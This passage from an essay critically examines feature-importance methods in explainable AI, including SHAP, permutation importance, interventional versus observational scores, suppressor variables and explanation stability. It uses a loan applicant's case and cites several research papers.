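In the AND model, the first flag to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 1. In the OR model, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each flag arrives first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5 in both models. But if Ana clears one flag, the AND bank's output falls to 0 and she gets her loan, while the OR bank's output stays at 1 and she doesn't.

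Symmetry and additivity together imply this result. The two flags are interchangeable, so symmetry requires them to have equal scores. Additivity requires the scores to sum to 1, so each flag gets 0.5. No method of computing the scores can distinguish the two banks without violating one of these requirements.

Equal shares are useful to anyone who wants to divide responsibility. An auditor can correctly conclude from them that each bank relies on tenure as much as on income in cases like Ana's. She can also add up the shares to find how much of a bank's refusals to attribute to income overall, without counting any refusal twice.

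The scores mislead Ana if she reads them as advice. She might wait two years to clear the tenure flag and then apply to the OR bank, which would refuse her again. If the banks drew their reasons for denial from these scores, both would give her the same two reasons. The scores can also mislead a developer who wants to know whether removing the tenure flag would change the decision in Ana's case. It would under the AND model but not under the OR model. Choosing equal shares therefore favours questions about how much each feature contributed to a decision over questions about what would change it. Developers and applicants ask both kinds of question, so the choice doesn't simply favour developers over applicants.

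The interaction between the flags would distinguish the banks. It is the output with both flags, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither, which gives +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Lundberg and Lee mention interaction effects as a promising next step. But 30 features have 435 pairs, so a complete table of interactions would be much harder to read than a list of 30 scores.

Lundberg and Lee tested whether people find the scores natural. On Mechanical Turk, they asked people to divide the credit for an outcome among its causes, and they compared the most common answer with the scores from SHAP and two rival methods. In one task, 30 people considered a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. In the other, 52 people divided $5 among three men who had won it in a quiz that paid the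 group for its best individual result. SHAP's scores matched people's answers much more closely than the rival methods' scores did.

The participants' agreement with SHAP on the sickness score doesn't show that sharing out credit helps anyone choose a treatment. They had to divide a total, which is what SHAP does, so their answers are evidence about how people share out credit. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives each symptom 1 point, the average of the 5 points it adds if it arrives first and the 3 it takes away if it arrives second. A doctor might conclude that curing the cough would lower the sickness score, but the cure would raise the score from 2 to 5.

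Kumar and colleagues point to research suggesting that people often don't want credit divided among causes. In one example from that research, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues see a fundamental conflict between this preference and splitting credit among all three causes. The conflict seems milder, because for a beetle with both mutations, and a baseline with none of the three causes, the Shapley formula gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so the ranking at least agrees with people's preference.

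### Does additivity belong only in linear models?

In Ana's original bank, additivity accurately describes the model. Average income would gain her exactly 10 points, average tenure 6, and both together 16. Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that additivity is appealing because it describes how coefficients behave in linear models with independent inputs. In more complex models, features interact and are often correlated, and the scores no longer behave this way. They criticize researchers for imposing additivity on these models anyway because it makes explanations tractable for the analyst and seemingly easy for the user, when the researchers could have built tools that handle the complexity.

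Kumar and colleagues show that the intuition can fail badly, using a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. SHAP gives all the features equal scores, whatever their values. If the model multiplies 10 by 0.1, for example, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. But adding 0.1 to the first feature would raise the output by only 0.01, while adding 0.1 to the second would raise it by 1.

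The charge is right about the fit but less convincing about the motive. Lundberg and Lee adopted the additive form because six existing methods already shared it, and exact SHAP values take a lot of computation, so "tractable" can't mean easy to compute. Additivity provides a short list of numbers whose total anyone can check. Choosing it reflects a preference for simplicity over detail, of the kind Kuhn found throughout science. Hancox-Li and Kumar accept that this preference may suit some purposes, but object mainly that proofs of uniqueness make it hard to see.

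### When a simplification becomes deceptive

One defence is that every explanation leaves things out. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations of a model can produce real scientific understanding if researchers acknowledge the approximations and test the results. This is plausible for a biologist who uses importance scores to decide which gene to study next, since the experiment will expose a bad lead. Oh limits the argument to scientific uses of accessible models, and it doesn't transfer easily to lending, where Ana can test her scores only by applying again.

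*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) offers a way to tell good simplifications from bad ones. Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion an idealization. The ideal gas law distorts only what doesn't matter to the result. It falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions make almost no difference. Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, in which deposits from roads spread only 5 km while deposits from farms travelled much further. The modellers limited the road deposits to save computation, but this attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and they later removed the limit.

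Sullivan asks what purpose an explanation has, whether the type of idealization suits that purpose, whether the method passes a test that reflects the relevant ideals, and whether users understand the explanation's limits. An idealization becomes deceptive when it fails at any of these stages or when the stages don't fit together. Elimination is one suitable test for methods that claim to identify the features that make a difference. The model must still give the same decision when any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed.

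SHAP can fail this test even when the scores are exact. Suppose a bank sends an application to manual review (an output of 1) when only one of two documents, a payslip and a tax return, shows that the applicant earns enough. Both of Ana's documents show that she does, so the output is 0, as it would be in a baseline where neither does. Whichever document is added first raises the output by 1, and the other lowers it by 1. Averaged over both orders, each document scores zero, even though changing either one would send her application to review.

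It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies the elimination test, and relies on indirect evidence, such as models that researchers built so that SHAP would hide the most important feature. The conclusion that leading methods run a considerable risk of failure is suitably cautious. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions, Shapley values give relevant features a score of zero and irrelevant ones a non-zero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. A feature counts as relevant here if it appears in some rule that guarantees the prediction and contains no unnecessary conditions. That definition is sensible for someone who wants to know what was sufficient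 for a decision, but it also reflects a choice about which question to answer, and someone who wants to divide credit could reject it.

The elimination test also misses the problem with the AND and OR banks. SHAP passes the test because it gives neither flag a score of zero, and so treats nothing as irrelevant. Only Sullivan's questions about purpose and about what users understand would reveal the error, because the same two scores are a harmless simplification for an auditor but misleading for Ana. Sullivan considers using several methods together so that each compensates for the others' distortions, but doubts that this would help outside technical audits, since conflicting explanations may confuse people.

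### What additive scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result than the individual examples so far, which a defender could dismiss as contrived. It applies to every method that is both complete, the paper's word for additive, and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model sums separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way.

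Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can learn from the scores how the model would respond to changes near a particular input, such as whether a somewhat higher value of one feature would raise or lower the output. They treat this as a statistical test in which the user sees the scores and decides between two possible behaviours, using any rule she likes. Her rule has a guaranteed success rate for models with each behaviour. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves 50% on each. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for complete and linear methods, the two guaranteed rates cannot sum to more than 100%, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than the coin toss.

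The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, and some of the baseline data must lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. When the baseline is the training data, one example outside the neighbourhood is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, so the theorem doesn't apply to Ana's original bank.

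The proof keeps the model's behaviour near Ana fixed and changes it elsewhere. Additivity requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output for Ana and its average output over the baseline. That average depends on the model's behaviour far from Ana, so changing that behaviour can produce any score. Her income can therefore get the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a change in it, and different scores in two models that respond identically.

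Kumar and colleagues give an example with one feature, x, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The output is 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the feature scores +2. She might take this as a reason to raise x further, but the output peaks at x = 1, so any change would lower it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most models. A trained network is also not an arbitrary member of its class. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of one-feature curves drawn at random, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used feature importance scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether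 the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The first experiment is less damaging to SHAP than it looks. It used a rule that recommended raising a feature if its score exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of zero, Ana's income score of −10 would lead to the advice that she earn less, even though the score is negative only because her income is below average. A sensible reader would take that into account. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's lowest value instead of its average. This is consistent with the rule being part of the problem, because nobody can be below the lowest value. Bilodeau and colleagues note that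 other researchers use scores in a similar way, so the experiment still counts against a common practice. The theorem doesn't share the experiment's weakness, because it covers every rule for reading the scores, including sensible ones.

They advise defining the task first and then finding the most direct way to do it, which often means running the model many times. To check whether a model reacts to any of ten pixels in a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the sensitive models with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this method can't always replace importance scores. Ana's question takes only a few runs. The bank can raise her income in the model from $3,100 in steps of $100 until it reaches $3,800, where the model would approve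 her.

But Ana can't run the bank's model herself. Unless someone obliges the bank to answer her question, the bank decides which task to define.

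## Credit models with correlated inputs: explaining the model or the world

Even a bank that wants to answer Ana has to decide whether to explain its formula or the people it lends to. So far we have assumed that income and job tenure vary independently, but people who have been in a job longer tend to earn more. The bank can explain what the formula does with each number, or what it can infer about an applicant from each number, including her other features. The two explanations agree when the inputs are unrelated, but when the inputs are correlated, the choice between them can change which feature counts as Ana's main problem.

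### Breiman's measure and the replies to it

The dispute goes back to the shuffling procedure for measuring importance, now called permutation importance. Breiman (2001) defended it in *Statistical Modeling*, an essay that urged statisticians to build the most accurate predictor they could, however opaque, and then extract information from it. The importance of feature j is the rise in the trained model's error after the shuffling:

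VIⱼ = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for case i, f is the model and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction.

One of Breiman's examples uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for each. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, mispredicted survival in 17.4% of cases. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was wrong in 12.3%. Shuffling identified variables 12 and 17 as important to the forest. A forest that used either one alone was wrong in 14.3% of cases, and a forest that used both did no better. The two variables are highly correlated, so they supply almost the same information.

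In this example, the results of Breiman's procedure conflict with his definition of an important variable as one whose deletion seriously harms prediction. If an analyst deletes variable 12 and trains a new forest, the forest can use variable 17 instead, and vice versa, so neither is important by the definition. Shuffling identifies both as important because the existing forest relies on both and isn't retrained. Breiman acknowledged the problem, noted that his procedure finds both variables, and admitted that importance did not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition.

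The journal printed replies from other statisticians. Brad Efron, who had analysed the same patients years earlier, asked in what sense such variables are "important" or "not important". He also objected that prediction is only occasionally enough. The post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the doctor who studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease.

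Bruce Hoadley worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac. He liked Breiman's measure but doubted that it could show which variables matter in general. In his experience, one team could match another's accuracy using different variables. So if x₁ is important in one model, someone can build an equally accurate model without it. In one of his own projects, for example, he built scorecards that used from 27 to 36 characteristics of each customer, and they all performed equally well on the test data.

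Hancox-Li and Kumar describe both men's replies as arguments against Breiman's conception of importance, and suggest that the replies show a more pluralistic path the field could have taken. They overstate Hoadley's opposition, but his point does limit what a score can establish. For example, a high score for income in one bank's model doesn't show that lenders need to know people's incomes.

Efron's question has more than one good answer. In *Remembering Leo Breiman*, Olshen (2010) notes that a predictor might be important because it predicts the outcome accurately by itself, or because the other predictors do worse without it. Variables 12 and 17 each predict well alone, but a new forest trained without one of the two would predict almost as well.

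### Inputs that no applicant has

Shuffling correlated features also creates impossible cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. The training data contains no such people, so the importance score partly reflects how the model happens to extrapolate.

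Hooker and Mentch show how shuffling correlated features can make a useless feature look important. They generated an outcome from x₁ and a little noise, and added a feature x₂ that does not affect the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained random forests on 200 cases. The forests predicted well where they had data, which was mostly where x₁ and x₂ were both high or both low. Shuffling x₂ produces cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂, where there is almost no data.

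A decision tree divides the cases into compartments and predicts the average outcome in each. A compartment that extends into the empty region gets its average from cases at one end of the data or the other. Some trees therefore predict as if x₁ were low, which raises the error and makes x₂ appear to matter.

Hooker and Mentch also ran a larger simulation with ten features, two of them correlated at 0.9. Linear models ranked all ten correctly. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true influence, and often above a feature with 20% more. When the features were independent, all the models ranked them correctly. The error therefore occurred only when a flexible model was trained on correlated features, a combination that Hooker and Mentch call very common.

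One remedy is to draw new values for a feature only from those that are plausible given the case's other features. Another is to remove the feature, train a new model and see how much accuracy falls. The first takes extra work because the analyst has to model how the features depend on one another, and the second because every feature needs a new model. The two methods produced similar rankings in the simulations.

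These remedies also change what the scores measure. They lower the scores of correlated features, because each can partly replace the other. If two features are perfect copies, both score zero, even if no other feature predicts the outcome. Hooker and Mentch found a milder case in bicycle rental data, where temperature ranked high under Breiman's measure but low when they shuffled it and retrained the model. Temperature surely affects rentals, so the other features presumably contained much of the same information.

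Whether impossible inputs are a defect depends on what the score is for. Such inputs can reach a working model, for example when a data supplier sends values in the wrong order or an applicant lies about her income. Shuffling a column simulates the supplier's mistake fairly well. An engineer who wants to know how much damage that mistake would do should test the model on these inputs, so Hooker and Mentch's title is too sweeping. But they are right about anyone who wants to learn which variables affect the outcome, including Breiman, who hoped to learn about the mechanism behind the data.

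### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

SHAP raises the same problem, because the analyst must choose values for the unknown features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two main options.

The interventional distribution fills in the unknown features with values from the whole population, whatever the known features are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

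This breaks the correlations, so it can produce impossible applicants. The observational distribution, which some researchers call conditional, uses only values that occur among people who share the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational formula but approximated it with the interventional one, which is much easier to compute. As a result, the values people calculated could differ from those the definition gives when features were correlated.

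The simplest example is a model f = x₁ with a second feature, x₂, that always equals x₁. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 for the person in question.

| Features known | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, observational |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two distributions give different results only when x₂ alone is known. The interventional calculation then uses the average for x₁, 0, regardless of x₂. The observational calculation uses 1 for x₁ because x₂ is 1. In the interventional column, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes before or after x₂, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the observational column, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5.

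Weaker correlations give intermediate results. If x₁ averages 0.6 among people whose x₂ is 1, the observational scores are 0.7 and 0.3.

Shapley's axioms don't determine which of the two distributions to use, because they apply only once somebody has defined v(S), and both definitions satisfy them. Some researchers add an axiom that any feature the model doesn't use must score zero. This rules out the observational scores, but only by assuming that the purpose is to explain the model.

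An engineer maintaining the model would want the scores 1 and 0, because they correctly show that she can stop buying x₂ without changing any prediction. If x₂ scored 0.5 instead, she might keep paying for it.

Now suppose an auditor is looking for proxy discrimination, where x₁ measures something about an applicant's neighbourhood and x₂ records her race, which the bank has left out of the model. The interventional score for race is zero, as it would be for any model that excludes race, however closely the model's decisions follow racial lines. From the observational score of 0.5, the auditor can see that the model's decisions are connected to race.

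Chen and colleagues show this with survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero observational score, because it is correlated with features the model uses. They suggest that observational scores can help detect hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, though they add that an ordinary correlation analysis could too.

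But the auditor can't rely on the observational scores alone. If the bank used race directly, with f = x₂, the scores would again be 0.5 and 0.5, so they don't distinguish using a proxy from using race directly. They also depend on which features the analyst includes. If a third feature were a perfect copy of the other two, each would score one third, so a bank could reduce the score for race by adding features correlated with it. Adding features wouldn't change the expected output when only race is known, which would still be 1. That number is more useful to the auditor because it measures how much the output differs by race. She could then use the interventional scores to check whether the model takes race as an input. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise calculates both kinds of score for its audit tool, the Equal Treatment Inspector.

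The choice also affects Ana. Suppose that among her bank's applicants, average tenure rises by one year for every extra $1,000 of monthly income, average monthly income rises by $250 for every extra year of tenure, and debts are unrelated to both.

| Distribution | Score for income | Score for tenure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | −10 | −6 | −16 |
| Observational | −7.25 | −8.75 | −16 |

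People who have been in their jobs for only a year earn $3,250 on average, so in the observational calculation Ana's short tenure also counts as evidence of a low income. The calculation therefore attributes part of the effect of her low income to her tenure. Her tenure replaces her income as the main factor against her, even though the bank's formula hasn't changed.

Observational scores are also less "true to the data" than the phrase suggests. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proves that these scores match the evidence each feature provides in the population if the model's probabilities are correct, the analyst fills in missing features from the observational distribution, and she averages probabilities instead of log odds, the scale on which many credit models add up their points.

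The choice of scale can make a large difference. Suppose the known features leave two equally likely possibilities, with log odds of 0 and 4. Their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities are 50% and about 98%, and their average converts back to log odds of about 1.05.

If the bank's model is wrong about the population, even perfectly calculated observational scores will reproduce its mistakes. They are also hard to calculate, because the analyst has to estimate how every group of features depends on the others. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this as a disadvantage compared with interventional scores.

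### The loan experiment

Chen and colleagues, who include both inventors of SHAP, argue that neither distribution is right in general. To find out which is better for loan applicants, they trained a logistic regression model to predict defaults using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They calculated both kinds of score for each applicant and ranked the applicant's features by each. They then went down each ranking, replacing up to ten features one at a time with their population averages, and measured after each change how far the predicted log odds of default had fallen.

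Changing features in the order given by the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the observational ranking. Chen and colleagues explain that observational scores give some credit to features the model barely uses, and changing those features has little effect on the prediction. They conclude that explanations should be true to the model in most applications of explainable AI, because people usually want to understand the model itself.

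The experiment could hardly have come out differently, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average. Changing the features with the highest scores first therefore gives the largest possible reduction at every step. In Ana's case, changing her income, which ranks first by interventional score, would bring her to 72 points, enough for a loan, while changing her tenure, which ranks first by observational score, would bring her to only 68. The experiment shows how large the difference can be on real data, but it doesn't test whether either ranking helps anyone borrow money.

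Hancox-Li and Kumar object that most applicants can't change one feature without changing others. They couldn't check the correlations because the original dataset was no longer public, but they argue that features in credit data are probably highly correlated. The features also included age, which applicants can't change to match the average. Hancox-Li and Kumar see the conclusion about "most applications" as evidence that Chen and colleagues put understanding the model ahead of understanding its effects on people.

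This is a good objection to the experiment, but it doesn't show that applicants need observational scores. Suppose Ana asks what would happen if she earned $3,800. The interventional approach assumes her tenure would stay at one year and predicts a score of 70. The observational approach predicts 75.6, because applicants who earn $3,800 have 3.8 years of tenure on average. But Ana can only earn that much by changing jobs, which would cut her tenure to zero and leave her with a score of 68. The observational prediction is further from the truth even though it takes the correlation into account, because it assumes a tenure typical of people with higher incomes, which Ana wouldn't have after changing jobs. She needs to know what a pay rise would cause, and neither distribution contains that information.

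The claim about "most applications" also has little support. Chen and colleagues don't survey how people use explanations, and observational scores do better in the second of their two main examples. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave some credit to genes the model had left out. A biologist choosing which genes to test next would want that, since she cares about the disease, not this particular model.

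Interventional scores also recovered more of the genes when Chen and colleagues switched to Elastic Net, a linear model that itself spreads weight among correlated features. Preparing the observational scores took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the new model took seconds. A scientist can therefore learn more about the world from interventional scores by building a different model, so model and data are less opposed than the paper's title suggests.

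When a bank uses a formula to refuse someone credit, it is sensible to start by explaining the formula, and Chen and colleagues say openly that they chose this approach. But the choice can favour the bank. If a regulator accepts only interventional scores, a bank that has removed race from its model can truthfully report that race had no importance.

### When importance is an error

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, are less willing to let each method define importance in its own way. They complain that researchers usually invent an algorithm first and then look for uses, so whatever the algorithm calculates becomes the definition of importance. They want researchers to state a formal problem and what would count as a correct answer before designing a method.

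One proposed requirement is the statistical association property, which a method has if it gives importance to a feature only when the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular methods lack this property because they give importance to suppressor variables, which are not associated with the outcome but improve a prediction by removing noise from another feature. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may still predict the disease better if it adjusts a patient's reading for her age.

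A similar case could arise in lending. Let y be 1 for applicants who will repay and −1 for those who will default, in equal numbers. An applicant's bank balance depends on her financial health and on how recently her employer paid her. In suitable units, with averages of zero,

x₁ = y + noise (her balance)

x₂ = noise (the effect of payday)

Suppose the noise is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, whether or not she will repay. Payday alone then doesn't help predict repayment, but the best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which always equals y.

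Suppose an applicant has a balance of 1 and a payday effect of 2. The model outputs −1, so it correctly predicts that she will default. The table gives her SHAP scores and two global measures. Permutation importance is the average increase in squared error. The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues favour for linear models, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output.

| Measure | Balance (x₁) | Payday effect (x₂) |
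| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional SHAP | +1 | −2 |
| Observational SHAP | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 7.33 | 5.33 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four measures give importance to payday. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives general formulas for a version of this example. It shows that both kinds of SHAP, permutation importance, Integrated Gradients and several other methods credit the suppressor, while Pattern and a few others give it zero. The observational scores account for the correlation between the features but still lack the property that Haufe and colleagues want.

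Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, call such scores false positives. They describe a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. An explanation that highlights both regions could lead a doctor to suspect the healthy one. Haufe and colleagues similarly warn auditors that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, to remove that attribute's influence from another feature. An auditor who saw only the high importance score might mistake this correction for bias.

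A feature can therefore have a non-zero score without being associated with the outcome. This is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on anyone's values. Whether the score is wrong is a separate question. The applicant's balance was above average, so she might reasonably ask why the bank refused her. Half of all applicants with a balance of 1 repay their loans. She was a bad risk because she had so little money just after payday, and an explanation that gave payday zero importance would leave that out.

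An engineer would also want to know that the model relies on payday. If she dropped payday because it scored zero, the model could no longer predict whether applicants with a balance of 1 will repay. If someone entered the wrong payday for an applicant, the model's output would change even though the applicant's finances had not.

The example thus separates Olshen's two senses of importance. Payday predicts nothing by itself, but the balance predicts much worse without it. Haufe and colleagues count a variable as important only if it predicts something by itself, while Breiman defines importance by the accuracy lost when a variable is missing. The example can't show which sense is correct.

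The requirement also works poorly for features that matter only in combination. To test their new method, PatternLocal, Gjølbye and colleagues use two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and an outcome that is positive when the signals have the same sign and negative otherwise. The model receives three features: s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, where d is noise. PatternLocal gives no importance to d and credits the other two, which Gjølbye and colleagues count as a success. But those two features, like d, are not individually associated with the outcome, because knowing one signal doesn't help predict whether the other has the same sign. Read literally, the statistical association property would make crediting them an error too. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need clear definitions of importance for complex cases.

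Haufe and colleagues accept that different purposes need different notions of a correct explanation. They argue that no single explanation can serve a regulator checking a hiring model for discrimination, a physician worried about misleading features in a clinical model and a developer who wants to remove unused inputs. The developer, they say, may need to know every feature the model uses. That would include suppressors, so their own example shows that the property isn't required for every purpose.

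Despite their call for formalization, Haufe and colleagues want to begin with users, as Hancox-Li and Kumar do. The first of their programme's six steps is to find out what users and other affected people need, for example through interviews and questionnaires. Researchers then turn those needs into formal requirements, design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it on data where the right answer is known and finally improve qualities such as robustness. Hancox-Li and Kumar are wary of formal definitions and benchmarks. Haufe and colleagues have the stronger case, because a precise requirement lets other people check whether a method does what its designers promise. Such a requirement was needed to show that a non-zero SHAP score is poor evidence of association.

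Formalizing Ana's question about what a pay rise would cause shows what is needed to answer it, though it doesn't provide the answer. Haufe and colleagues cite work that defines the task as finding the smallest set of actions that would change a model's decision. In general, this requires complete knowledge of how the applicant's features affect one another, which observational data alone cannot provide. A bank that recommends a change without this knowledge is guessing at how it would affect Ana, even if it has calculated her scores precisely.

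Somebody also has to decide which needs to formalize. Haufe and colleagues concede that no formal test can show whether a requirement captures what people wanted, and they recommend seeking consensus among experts from different disciplines and professions. Such a group might agree fairly easily that a doctor shouldn't mistake a noise probe for a sign of epilepsy. They would find it harder to agree on whether a bank should report the features its formula uses or the groups its decisions affect, especially if the bank took part and its applicants did not.

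## Robustness: when similar people should get similar explanations

Suppose a bank rejects Ana and her neighbour, who have almost the same income, debts and job tenure. If they compare explanations and find that the bank blamed Ana's income but her neighbour's debts, both will suspect that it picked its reasons at random. Many researchers share this intuition. They want explanation methods to be stable, so that similar inputs receive similar explanations, or more broadly robust, so that explanations also stay similar after small changes to the model or the method.

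### A measure of stability

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed a way to measure how similar the explanations for similar inputs are. They give two reasons for wanting this stability. First, an explanation of how a model behaves around a particular case should stay roughly the same for very similar cases. Second, people who use a simple explanation to predict what a complex model would do with slightly different inputs can rely on it only if it still holds for those inputs.

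To compute the measure for an input x, a researcher searches all the inputs x′ within a small distance ε. She looks for the one whose explanation differs most from x's, relative to how far away it is:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Here φ(x) is the list of importance scores for x, and the double bars denote distance. L is a local estimate of a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. A low L means a stable explanation. Some features, such as the type of a criminal charge, can't change by tiny amounts, so for these Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search only among real cases in the test data.

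They tested SHAP, LIME and five methods designed for neural networks. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores.

On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP were stable when they explained a linear classifier, but their scores for a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points. With a random forest trained on housing data, the search found two almost identical cases with very different explanations. Adding slight noise to an image of a handwritten digit barely changed a classifier's confidence but greatly changed LIME's explanation. Another network classified a dog in a photograph as a bull mastiff with a probability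 of 0.7308. An altered version that looked the same to a person got 0.7307, but the map of the pixels the output was most sensitive to looked very different.

Some of this instability may come from the models. Both maps of the dog could have been right, because a network's sensitivity to particular pixels can change while its output stays the same. A random forest's output changes in jumps, and additive scores have to jump with it. At such a jump L has no upper limit, however accurate the method. *There is More to Attention* (2025) similarly objects that L penalises a correct explanation of an unstable model. It describes an alternative measure that penalises a change in the explanation only when the model's behaviour stays the same.

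L also depends on the format of the scores. A method that reports how many points Ana's original bank gives per unit of each feature would give every applicant the same scores, so L would be 0. With SHAP, an extra $100 of debt payments changes the debt score by 2 points, and L is 20 if the bank records money in thousands of dollars but 2 if it records money in dollars. All these scores describe the bank's formula accurately.

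Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call robustness a crucial property but say that no value of L is ideal for every purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. If the purpose is to trace an output back to its inputs, as in debugging, the explanation should probably include the noise. If the purpose is to understand the phenomenon as well as the model, the explanation should concentrate on what the model uses consistently, and it may need to be more stable than the model.

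Later work often drops this condition. Sarpong and Commey list a finite Lipschitz constant among the axioms that researchers have proposed for feature attribution. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) includes stability under small changes in a reliability index. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) says that automated measures, including stability, "enable a fair and objective comparison" between methods. Benchmarks now rank methods by such scores.

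Researchers don't agree on what to compare. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists measures that divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the model's internal representation or its output. Its own measure assesses how consistently a method ranks features across repeated runs. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls an explanation stable if adding more features to those it selected doesn't change the model's prediction. A method could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

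### Robustness as evidence about the world

In *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, Hancox-Li (2020) develops Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's remark about purposes into an argument. He first separates several questions that people might want an explanation to answer. They might ask how a model treats inputs close to one case, how it treats inputs in general, or what change would have led to another outcome. They might also ask how the model captures real patterns, such as the tendency of people who have repaid past loans to repay the next one, and only this question is about the world as well as the model.

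Hancox-Li next argues that robustness is evidence of real patterns. Philosophers and scientists have long held, following the biologist Richard Levins, that a result is more credible if people can derive it in several partly independent ways. Hancox-Li gives three reasons. If methods with different assumptions agree, the result doesn't depend on the assumptions that differ. If small changes in the input don't change a result, measurement errors of that size won't either. Finally, several independent methods are unlikely to all be wrong at once. If three such methods each have a 20% chance of error, all three will be wrong only 0.8% of the time, so together they can be more reliable than a single method with a 5% chance of error.

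He concludes that robustness is desirable to the extent that we want to find real patterns. Someone who only wants to check the model's mathematics does not need it.

The argument is sound, but independence is hard to achieve. LIME and SHAP query the same model, so if the model has learned a coincidence, both may show it. Models trained on the same records share the errors in those records. Hancox-Li acknowledges that it is hard to say which methods count as independent. Stability among neighbouring inputs is even weaker evidence. One method produces all the explanations, so their agreement protects mainly against small errors in the data. Hancox-Li also expects similar phenomena to have similar explanations, apart from a few chaotic systems. But laws and company policies contain many sharp cut-offs, which are also real patterns.

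### Equally accurate models, different explanations

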